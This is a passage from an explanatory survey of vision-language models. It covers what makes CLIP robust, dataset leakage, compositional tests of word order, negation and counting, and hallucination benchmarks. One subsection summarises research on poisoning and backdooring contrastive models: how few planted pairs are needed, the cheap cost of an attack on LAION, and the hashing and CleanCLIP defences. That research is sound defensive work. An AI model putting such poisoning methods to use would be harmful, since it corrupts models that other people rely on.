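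The remaining possible causes were the prompts and the contrastive loss. Testing over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names changed CLIP's accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing in random guesses would produce. Training with contrastive losses on ImageNet's images without text also gave little or no effective robustness. The researchers conclude that the training distribution is almost solely responsible for CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on a wide range of unlabelled images.

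This result is strong evidence that some factors do not matter for robustness, but much weaker evidence about which ones do, because "the training distribution" covers everything from the share of cartoons to the choice of camera angles.

### Six sources and their mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs by training CLIP models on 5 to 15 million pairs from each. The sources were Flickr, LAION, the alt-text collection Conceptual Captions 12M, the discussion site Reddit, the picture agency Shutterstock, and Wikipedia.

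No source was best on every test. Shutterstock's pairs did best on sketches, and Reddit's gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, perhaps because people post snapshots of objects around the house. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources lay on the same line. Wikipedia's pairs, though carefully edited, did not generally beat those from sources with minimal filtering.

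When a model was trained on 7.5 million pairs each from Flickr and LAION, its effective robustness fell between those of models trained on either source alone, rather than combining the strengths of both. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other, and using all 30 million available pairs gave the same pattern. The extra data can still raise accuracy, but the model stays on the same line, so its effective robustness does not improve.

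Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, and found that the combined model fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how adding a new source would affect robustness without retraining on all the data.

This suggests that the robustness gained from a dataset such as ALIGN's, which takes alt-text in roughly the proportions found on the web, is an average over whatever the web contains. Adding pages unlike the tests would then dilute it. But the experiments used at most 30 million pairs, far fewer than ALIGN's 1.8 billion.

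### Copies of the test pictures

A simpler explanation for high scores would be that the training data contained the test images. ImageNet's variants are public and many of their images come from the web, so a crawler may well collect them again.

The developers checked their training images for near-duplicates of test pictures. For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues could not compare every training image with every test picture, so they first sorted images into 4,000 groups by their embeddings. For each image, they found the ten nearest groups and listed all 120 ways of choosing three of them. They directly compared only images that shared at least one such trio, and counted them as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.975. For PaLI, Chen and colleagues removed about 36 million images, or 0.36% of WebLI, that were near-duplicates of pictures in 68 datasets.

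Alayrac and colleagues found 1,314 possible copies of benchmark images among Flamingo's web images, a rate about 500 times lower than the one Chen and colleagues found. Part of the gap arises because Chen and colleagues checked against ten times as many datasets and included those datasets' training images. Looser matching may explain some of the rest. Neither figure shows how many test images leak into web data in general.

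Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted how many pictures in each test had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and how many had one in ImageNet's training set.

| Test | Pictures | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
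| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case for LAION is ImageNet-Sketch, where 3.1% of the test pictures had leaked into the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 49% of all sketches. Even if memorization explained the whole 20-point difference, it would add only about 0.6 points to the total score. Leakage is therefore a real but small flaw, and on the standard ImageNet test it favours the older classifiers.

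### Similar pictures and shared styles

Training images that closely resemble test images could matter more than exact copies. A sketch of a terrier that isn't in the test may still help a model recognize one that is. In the same study, accuracy was 35% for the test sketches least similar to any training picture, and it rose steadily as that similarity increased. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because common and easily drawn objects may be easier to recognize anyway, and they also have more similar pictures on the web.

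Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the web images that most resembled the test pictures and retrained. They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-identical images, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test picture, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar. For example, if a test sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet picture, they deleted every LAION image that scored above 0.6 against that sketch. The remaining web data was no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training set is.

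| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without images too similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points but stayed about 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model. The researchers concluded that similar training pictures are a factor but not the main one, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied dataset.

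A year later, an overlapping team, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. The deletion had removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test's sketches of dogs, but it had left sketches of other things, and a model can learn from those what a sketch looks like. They found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly corrected dataset, more than ten million images, was still renditions.

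To remove a whole style, the researchers first labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the picture kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort LAION-200M, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images selected from a validation sample were correctly classified. They left out doubtful images, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, since some of those also contained the wrong kind of picture.

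They trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million pairs. The scores are averages over the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Tests with natural images | Tests with art and sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without art in the training data, accuracy on the cleaned art tests fell by more than half. On the original, uncleaned tests, it fell from 40.7% to 22.0%. The accuracy ratio between the first and third models stayed near 0.4 on most rendition tests for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pairs, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

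The remaining 17.8% may be an overestimate. On a separate labelled sample, only 95% of the images classified as natural were natural, so the "natural" set may include up to three million non-natural images.

Photographs helped a little. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of photographs, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on art. Still, adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

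These two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The first shows that CLIP doesn't need training images that closely match each test picture, while the second shows that it does need training images in the same style. CLIP's robustness to art therefore comes largely from training on art. The same probably explains ALIGN's 92.2% on ImageNet-R, because none of its filters removed drawings. One of ALIGN's six published sample pairs has the text "moustache seamless wallpaper design", which suggests that the image isn't a photograph.

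The explanation doesn't extend to natural images. CLIP had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet when trained on natural images alone as when trained on all of LAION. Something about web photographs, perhaps their range of viewpoints and settings, makes models less dependent on how ImageNet's pictures look. No experiment has yet isolated the cause for photographs as clearly as one has for art.

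### How often a concept appears

If models learn a style mainly from examples of it, they may learn objects the same way. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appears in the training data of CLIP models and image generators. They counted an image-text pair only if its text named the concept and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image.

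Across datasets from 3 to 400 million pairs, and for both classification and search, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching pairs, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Suppose a concept has 1,000 matching pairs, a model recognises it 30% of the time, and $b$ is 10 points.

| Pairs that show and name the concept | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
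|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | |
| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 900,000 |

Each equal gain in accuracy requires ten times as much data as the one before. Making the dataset ten times as large gives every concept ten times as many pairs, so in this example every concept gains 10 points. Repeated tenfold increases therefore leave a bird that started with 1,000 pairs 30 points behind a dog breed that started with a million, until accuracy on the dog breed reaches its ceiling.

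The formula comes from comparing different concepts in one dataset, so it may not predict the effect of adding pairs for a single concept. Rare things may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. They found the same straight-line relationship after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and again in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Neither check accounts for how hard each concept is to recognise.

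More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies were also correlated across the four datasets, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97 for each pair, even though the datasets' makers collected them in very different ways. A concept that is rare in one web crawl, such as wormsnakes, will therefore probably be rare in another.

To test rare concepts directly, the team collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird, with hand-checked labels. They named the set "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Some of those models had trained on WebLI, the source of PaLI's pairs. The gap narrowed among larger models, however, where each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

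Wang and colleagues' later work with 100 billion pairs supports this, since rare languages gained more from the extra data than common ones did. Adding data does help with rare cases, but slowly and at great expense.

The counts also give a rough measure of mismatch. The image and text had no listed concept in common in 5.3% of LAION-400M's pairs, 16.8% of pairs in the three-million-pair Conceptual Captions, and 36.5% of YFCC-15M's. These pairs are not necessarily mismatched, because the tagger makes mistakes and a text such as "our summer in Kaikoura" may be true of a beach photograph but name nothing on the list. LAION's CLIP filter presumably helps explain its low figure. The higher figure for Conceptual Captions suggests that even cleaned text can miss the content of its picture.

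### Deliberately false pairs

The errors discussed so far are accidental. Someone could also publish false image-text pairs on purpose, an attack called data poisoning. Unlike random mismatches, planted pairs all train the model toward the same error, and they can concern something so rare that the data contains few correct pairs to counteract them.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how few planted image-text pairs are needed to corrupt a model. They trained CLIP-style models on the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions. Planting three pairs (0.0001%) could make a model misclassify one particular picture. Planting about 300 (0.01%) could create a backdoor, which made the model misclassify pictures containing a small added patch. ALIGN's dataset is 600 times as large, so these experiments don't establish how many pairs an attacker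 would need there.

An attacker could afford to control such a share of a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that control over 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about 60 dollars. This is possible because LAION provides links to images, and the image at a link may change after the dataset's makers have checked it.

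Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that anyone who downloads the data can reject altered files. This protects against later substitution, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed again. It does not detect image-text pairs that were already false when the makers collected them.

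*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a repair for a model that has already learned a backdoor. The poisoned model is trained further on clean image-text pairs, with an added loss that compares each image and each text with an altered copy of itself. This greatly weakened the planted association. Further training of the image encoder on labelled images also removed the backdoor. Both repairs need data that the developer can trust, and collecting unchecked pairs from the web was meant to avoid that need.

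## Tests of matching models: word order, negation, counting and text in images

ImageNet and its variants test whether a model can name the main object in a picture, which requires little more than matching single words to objects. To test whether a model uses the rest of a sentence, researchers give it one image and two captions that differ in one way, such as the order of two nouns. The model passes if it gives the correct caption the higher score.

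*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) paired a photograph of a grazing horse with two captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions contain the same words, so a model that treats text as a "bag of words", ignoring their order, can only guess and would be right half the time. BLIP, a model trained partly with a contrastive loss, gave the false caption a probability of 81%.

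### Word order

The horse example comes from ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built from photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. In 23,937 cases, the false caption swaps the two things in a relation. A small version of CLIP averaged about 60% correct on these, with each relation weighted equally. It got 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up nearly two thirds of the cases. In another 28,748 cases, the false caption swaps two attributes, turning a crouched cat and an open door into "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP got 62% of these right.

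*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test with 400 hand-written examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, one caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the other describes a shopping cart in a tree.

| Score | What the model has to get right | Chance | People | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The caption for each of the two images | 25 | 89.5 | 30.8 |
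| Image | The image for each of the two captions | 25 | 88.5 | 10.5 |
| Group | All of these choices | 16.7 | 85.5 | 8.0 |

For the group score, both true pairings have to score above both false ones. Only one of the six ways to pick the top two of four pairings is right, so chance is one in six. CLIP can fall below chance because it often gives the same image the higher score for both captions, which always fails.

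Some of the examples test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. A model that failed all of these but got the rest right would still score at least 68%, so these examples cannot explain a score of 8%.

ARO has a different flaw, which is that a program can reject some false captions without seeing the photograph. In the horse example, it only has to detect that grass eating a horse is implausible. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two such "blind" programs, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten existing test tasks, a blind program beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

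For their own test, also called SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions, then checked by hand that each was false for its image. They also measured how plausible and grammatical each true caption was compared with its false partner, and discarded examples until neither kind had an overall advantage. On the remaining 7,512 examples, the blind programs score about 50%. The table compares people, a small CLIP model and a much larger model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on LAION's data.

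| Change in the false caption | People | CLIP, 0.15 billion weights | OpenCLIP, 2.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 100 | 90.9 | 96.7 |
| One attribute replaced | 99 | 80.1 | 88.1 |
| One relation replaced | 97 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| An object added | 99 | 77.2 | 92.2 |
| An attribute added | 99 | 68.8 | 84.5 |
| Two objects swapped | 99 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Two attributes swapped | 100 | 64.0 | 74.9 |

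The larger model is better at detecting a wrong word, but hardly better at detecting that two objects have been swapped. Models from the DataComp benchmark show the same pattern. Between the benchmark's smallest and largest versions, accuracy rose from 57% to 96% on replaced objects but only from 51% to 65% on swapped ones.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples with photographs, videos and medical images. One part adds a statement about what is absent, such as "There is no dog in the image", to an ordinary search caption. On COCO, CLIP ranked the right photograph among its first five results in 54.8% of searches with the original captions and 48.0% with the added statements. The drop is small presumably because the rest of the caption still identifies the photograph.

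The other part is a multiple-choice test in which four captions differ in what they affirm or deny. CLIP chose correctly for 39% of COCO images, where chance is 25%. On another set of photographs, it scored 82% when the correct caption named only things that were present, but 3% when it named only something absent. For a picture of a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is true, but a model that ignores "not" gives a higher score to "This image does not include a dog" because the picture shows a dog.

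Neither a model seven times as large nor SigLIP did better. Two medical matching models were 15.8 and 33.2 points less accurate on chest X-rays when they had to decide whether an image did or did not show a condition than when they had to choose between two conditions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *NegVQA* that text-generating models also struggle with negation.

### Counting

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, which has 540 web images of two to ten similar objects, 60 for each number. An automatic search found more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten", so balancing the set meant discarding most of the pictures of pairs.

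Guessing among CountBench's nine possible numbers gives 11% accuracy. *CountCLIP* (2024), an attempt to repeat the work on a small budget, measured 27.5% for a small CLIP model. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) shortened every caption to a number and a noun, and measured 43% for an OpenCLIP model of the same design and 64% for a larger one. OpenCLIP may have an unfair advantage because it trained on LAION, the source of CountBench's images.

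Models also count small groups better than large ones. The test may understate this gap, since its pictures of larger groups are more often simple flat arrangements than real scenes.

### A loss that seldom needs word order

If only one caption in a batch mentions both a horse and grass, the model can match it to its image from those two words alone, so learning which one is eating the other barely lowers the contrastive loss.

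To test this explanation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in COCO's captions and repeated the usual search test. CLIP's image-to-text R@1 fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, and BLIP's from 81.4% to 69.0%. They call such losses marginal, although CLIP lost about a third of its score. Still, a model that can't use word order at all would keep most of its score on this test.

A second possible cause is the limit that Kang and colleagues see in any single embedding. But Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings do record which shape has which colour. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a text-only encoder separates "flowers" from "not flowers" along a consistent direction. CLIP's text encoder puts the two phrases in nearly the same place. This comparison doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because a text-only encoder doesn't have to match images, but it suggests that CLIP's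 training is a large part of the problem.

### What people leave out of captions

A third cause is reporting bias, the tendency of caption writers to leave out the obvious. Someone who posts a photograph from a match writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Kamath and colleagues trace this to ordinary rules of conversation. "A cat left of a dog" is accurate, but it suggests that the position matters, so most people write "a cat and a dog". Similarly, people don't caption a picture of a dog "there are no parrots" unless someone expected to see parrots in it.

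They searched LAION-2B-en for words that express position, number, negation or time order, then checked 100 captions of each kind by hand to estimate how many used those words to describe something visible. The "under" in "Jeans under $25", for example, doesn't describe a position. The table shows the results alongside the accuracy of two OpenCLIP models on a test of each skill.

| | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
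|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions containing such a word (%) | 0.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Captions that really use it (%, estimated) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy, 0.15 billion weights | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| Accuracy, 1 billion weights | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| Chance | 25 | 11.1 | 25 | 50 |

Counting is the skill that captions cover best and the one where the models are furthest above chance. For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions. Colours are also easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse look similar in a way that "before a game" and "before an exam" do not.

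Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helps, using 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion image-text pairs. More computation did not improve performance on position or time order, and it helped only very slightly with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. They acknowledge that these trends might not hold at much larger scales.

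Even at a tenth of a percent, two billion captions include two million that state a position, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when a caption does mention a position or a number, its other words are usually enough to pick out the image, so the model can ignore the detail and still achieve a low loss.

A model that also trained on captions translated into English from other languages did worse on three of the four skills and slightly better on negation, where it still scored below chance.

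Asking people for the missing details works much better. Kamath and colleagues asked paid annotators to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, two captions contained a meaningful negation and 23 contained a count. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of detail, those numbers rose to 52 and 39. Requiring only that captions have at least 50 words roughly doubled how often they mentioned positions and counts but produced no negations, so longer captions don't solve the problem in general.

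The researchers could not afford to train a model on captions collected this way, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5, a text-generating model, on 26,000 further examples. When 39% of these involved counting, its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of ordinary examples, it reached 50.7%. The gain is modest, but because only the mix of examples differed, it is better evidence of a cause than the match between word frequencies and scores.

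### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Web captions also often repeat text visible in the image, such as the title on a book cover or the slogan on a poster. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-reading program over nearly all of LAION-2B-en. About 55% of the images contained text, and in 33% of all pairs at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. About 15% of all caption words matched visible text exactly, or 30% allowing for misread letters.

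Most of these captions are accurate, but a model can match them to their images by reading, without learning what anything looks like. Lin and colleagues trained small models on three million pairs whose images all contained text. A model reached 19.3% on ImageNet when no caption word appeared in the image, about the same as with randomly chosen pairs, but only 1.2% when every caption word did. The low score therefore came from captions that repeated the text in the images, not from the text alone.

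Filtering by CLIP score makes this distortion worse because it favours pairs whose score depends on text visible in the image. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the images, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. They then grouped pairs by how much the score depended on visible text and trained a model on each group. The most dependent group had the highest average score, 0.376, but its model reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose when the text was removed averaged 0.319, and their model reached 18.1%.

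Text in an image can mislead a model that has learned to read. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in different forms, including its written name. As a result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP recognised an apple as an iPod when it carried a handwritten note with the word "iPod", a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza", and a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture contained dollar signs. These demonstrations don't establish how often a label would mislead the model.

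OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to the model's high level of abstraction, which covers symbols as well as literal pictures. The LAION results add a simpler reason, which is that training on the captions rewards models for reading text in images. When Lin and colleagues showed models a single word on a blank background, the average similarity score between the picture and the word was 0.32 for CLIP and 0.37 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on data filtered using CLIP. The average was 0.16 for a model trained on 107 million LAION pairs without detectable text in the images.

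That model reached only 52.6% on ImageNet against CLIP's 63.3%, though it was trained on about a quarter as many pairs. Removing text can also weaken a model's ability to read, which is often useful. When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP on three million pairs with text in every image, it scored 19.1% on TextVQA, compared with 15.4% when trained on random pairs, but its COCO captioning score fell from 115.6 to 108.9. Chen and colleagues found that image encoders trained on web pairs did much better on TextVQA than those trained on labels. Captions that repeat words visible in the image probably contributed to this advantage.

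### Training on captions that nearly fit

If random batches are too easy, developers can add near misses, known as hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding a similar photograph for every image in a batch and a false copy of every caption with two words or phrases swapped. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from about 60% to 80% on ARO's relations and from 62% to 71% on its attributes, with little loss in ordinary classification and search.

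NegCLIP still failed on some relations despite its average gain. It remained at 50% for left and right, and its accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. Hsieh and colleagues also found that much of the gain came from quirks in the false captions. On swapped words in the older style of test, NegCLIP scored 94%, and a CLIP model trained further on COCO without hard negatives scored 69%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, they scored 75% and 71%. A version trained with negated captions as false examples reached 99.5% on the corresponding test, where every caption containing "no" or "not" was wrong.

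Alhamoud and colleagues rewrote the captions of about 10 million web images to include negation. A language model proposed objects likely to appear in each scene, a detector confirmed that they were absent, and the language model wrote new captions mentioning their absence. The table gives CLIP's results on COCO after further training. The first two columns show how often the right photograph was among the first five results.

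| Further training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus multiple-choice training | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The original captions alone account for two thirds of the improvement in search with negation. Multiple-choice training gave the best result on multiple-choice questions but lowered search scores by several points. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a worse side effect, in which some models trained on artificial negations begin to link queries with unrelated images. ConCLIP, an earlier model built to handle negation, gives "no dog" and "no cat" almost the same embedding.

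Models may not need hard negatives to learn word order. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) trains SigLIP further with ordinary captions and an objective centred on the concepts in them. NegCLIP still beats the resulting model on parts of SugarCrepe, but not on its successor, SugarCrepe++. According to the paper, the newer test is preferable because models can exploit SugarCrepe too, although it was designed to fix this fault in earlier tests.

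### Where current encoders stand

SigLIP 2's denser training objectives, such as captioning and locating objects, should reward it for capturing details that a random batch does not require. *CompoSET* (2026) compares SigLIP 2 with older encoders. In the table, the CLIP model is a small version, while SigLIP and SigLIP 2 share a larger design. SigLIP's results are given as ranges of statistical uncertainty.

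| Test | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 16.7 | 7.5 | 9.4 to 15.8 | 15.2 |
| What'sUp (positions) | 16.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 4.2 |
| ColorSwap (exchanged colours) | 16.7 | 8.7 | 31.7 to 42.6 | 39.7 |
| SugarCrepe | 50 | 78.6 | 82.5 to 84.6 | 84.3 |
| SugarCrepe++ | 50 | 65.5 | 72.5 to 75.0 | 75.8 |

Both newer encoders are much better than the small CLIP at matching colours to objects, but they still score below chance on Winoground and close to zero on positions. SigLIP 2 scores almost the same as SigLIP on these five tests. It does clearly worse on another test, BiVLC, scoring 49.5 against a range of 58.2 to 61.8. So the denser objectives improved ordinary search but have done little for word order.

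*Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) trains SigLIP further on pairs that differ by a small change in meaning. This raised its Winoground group score from 3.75% to 7.25%, a gain of 14 examples out of 400. The starting score is well below the range *CompoSET* reports for an encoder of the same design, so details of the test procedure may affect the score as much as the new training does. When the researchers attached the original and improved encoders to language models and trained all the weights, the two performed about equally well.

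## Tests of text-generating models: invented objects and ignored images

Flamingo generates its answers with a language model that was trained only on text and then frozen. Its developers acknowledged in 2022 that the expectations this model carries over from its training are generally helpful but may contribute to occasional hallucinations and ungrounded guesses.

A model can describe an image wrongly for three reasons. The image encoder may have missed a detail, the language model may have overridden a detail that the encoder captured, or the model may have learned to mention things that aren't in the image from training captions that did the same. The output looks alike in all three cases, so researchers need tests that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

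Researchers check the encoder by asking the model about pairs of images that the encoder represents almost identically, or by fitting a simple classifier to the encoder's output. They check the language model by showing pictures that contradict common knowledge, adding false text to the question, or leaving out the image. Checking the effect of the training captions would require training two otherwise identical models, one on captions that mention things not visible in the image and one on captions that don't, which none of the tests described here does.

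### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, from 2018, is one of two older measures that still shape this field, as Wang, Cui and colleagues recount in *PVFH-Bench* (2026). It compares the objects a caption mentions with those that annotators marked in the image. If the caption is "a dog catches a frisbee beside a bench" and the image has no bench, the model invented one of three objects. A model can improve its score by writing less, and the measure doesn't work for objects that the annotators had no label for.

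POPE (2023) tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dining table in the image?" For questions whose correct answer is no, it picks absent objects at random, from the most common ones in the dataset, or from those that often appear with something in the picture. With the last method, a question about a table is hard if the photograph shows a plate and a fork on somebody's lap and no table.

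Accuracy on such questions can hide a tendency to say yes. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, half about objects that are present.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the 50 objects that are present | 49 | 36 |
| "Yes" to the 50 objects that are absent | 15 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 64% | 38% |

Model A reports 30% of the absent objects as present, while model B misses 28% of the present ones. If only ten of the 100 objects were present, A's accuracy would drop to about 73% and B's would rise to about 94%. Reports of POPE scores should therefore include the share of "yes" answers. Training on web captions may encourage false "yes" answers, because captions almost never mention absent objects.

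Leading models increasingly score near the maximum on simple tests of this sort, according to *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Their test makes the absence harder to notice. They start with a real photograph of two things that usually occur together, remove one with an image editor, and ask about it. For example, they show a skateboard without wheels and ask what the wheels are made of. The Qwen and InternVL models they tested, all with public weights, answered between 33% and 65% of these questions correctly.

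This test measures how strongly a model associates one thing with another, but not where it learned the association. Real skateboards have wheels, so a model can learn to associate the two from accurate captions just as well as from inaccurate ones.

Wang and colleagues separate the effect of a lookalike object from the effect of a misleading question. For each of 258 COCO photographs, a model picked one visible object and one absent object that resembles it, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The accuracies below are averages over ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode.

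| What the question asks | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visible object is in the image | Yes | 97.4% |
| Whether the absent lookalike is in the image | No | 77.8% |
| Where a randomly chosen absent object is | It isn't there | 72.8% |
| Where the absent lookalike is | It isn't there | 43.5% |

A model may answer that there is no magazine in a picture when asked directly, but say which side the magazine is on when the question assumes it is there. For the five models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered average accuracy on questions that make this kind of false assumption from 60.9% to 40.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models keep the false premise as they reason and come to treat weak visual cues as evidence for it.

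The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. One Qwen model chose the object pairs, and another graded the answers. With a second, independent grader, the drop from ordinary absent objects to lookalikes was nearly the same, so the grading is probably sound.

### Images that CLIP cannot tell apart

Most open text-generating models of early 2024 used CLIP's image encoder unchanged. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for what this encoder misses. The researchers looked for pairs of images with similar CLIP embeddings but different embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. The images in such a pair probably differ visibly in a way that CLIP's embeddings leave out. The researchers inspected each pair, found the difference and wrote a question about it.

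A model gets credit only if it answers the question correctly for both images in a pair. Guessing at random between two answers would succeed a quarter of the time, and giving the same answer twice would always fail. Every model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

The design suggests that the encoder causes the errors but doesn't prove it, because the patch features that a text-generating model uses may still record a difference that CLIP's single embedding loses.

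### Animals with an extra leg

When a picture contradicts common knowledge, the answer a language model would predict from prior knowledge conflicts with what the picture shows. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and reviewed the pictures by hand. They similarly altered six other kinds of picture. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

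| Altered pictures | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess positions with one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |
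| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The average over all seven is 17.05%. Chance is 50% on the yes-or-no questions about illusions. All five models were right every time on unaltered versions of the familiar subjects.

The models gave exactly the familiar number or the standard answer 75.7% of the time. This suggests that they recognised the subject and gave the usual value, since poor counting alone would have produced scattered errors. Removing the background, which helps to identify the subject, more than doubled accuracy to 38.1%, while writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

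Vo and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the output of image encoders, and it got the leg question right 95.26% of the time. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, so the fault presumably lay later in the model. They cannot have run this check on the five tested models, whose weights are not public, but it is the best evidence that the language model can override information from the encoder.

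Some of the pictures are hard for people too. Those who answered under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

### Separating the two causes in one picture

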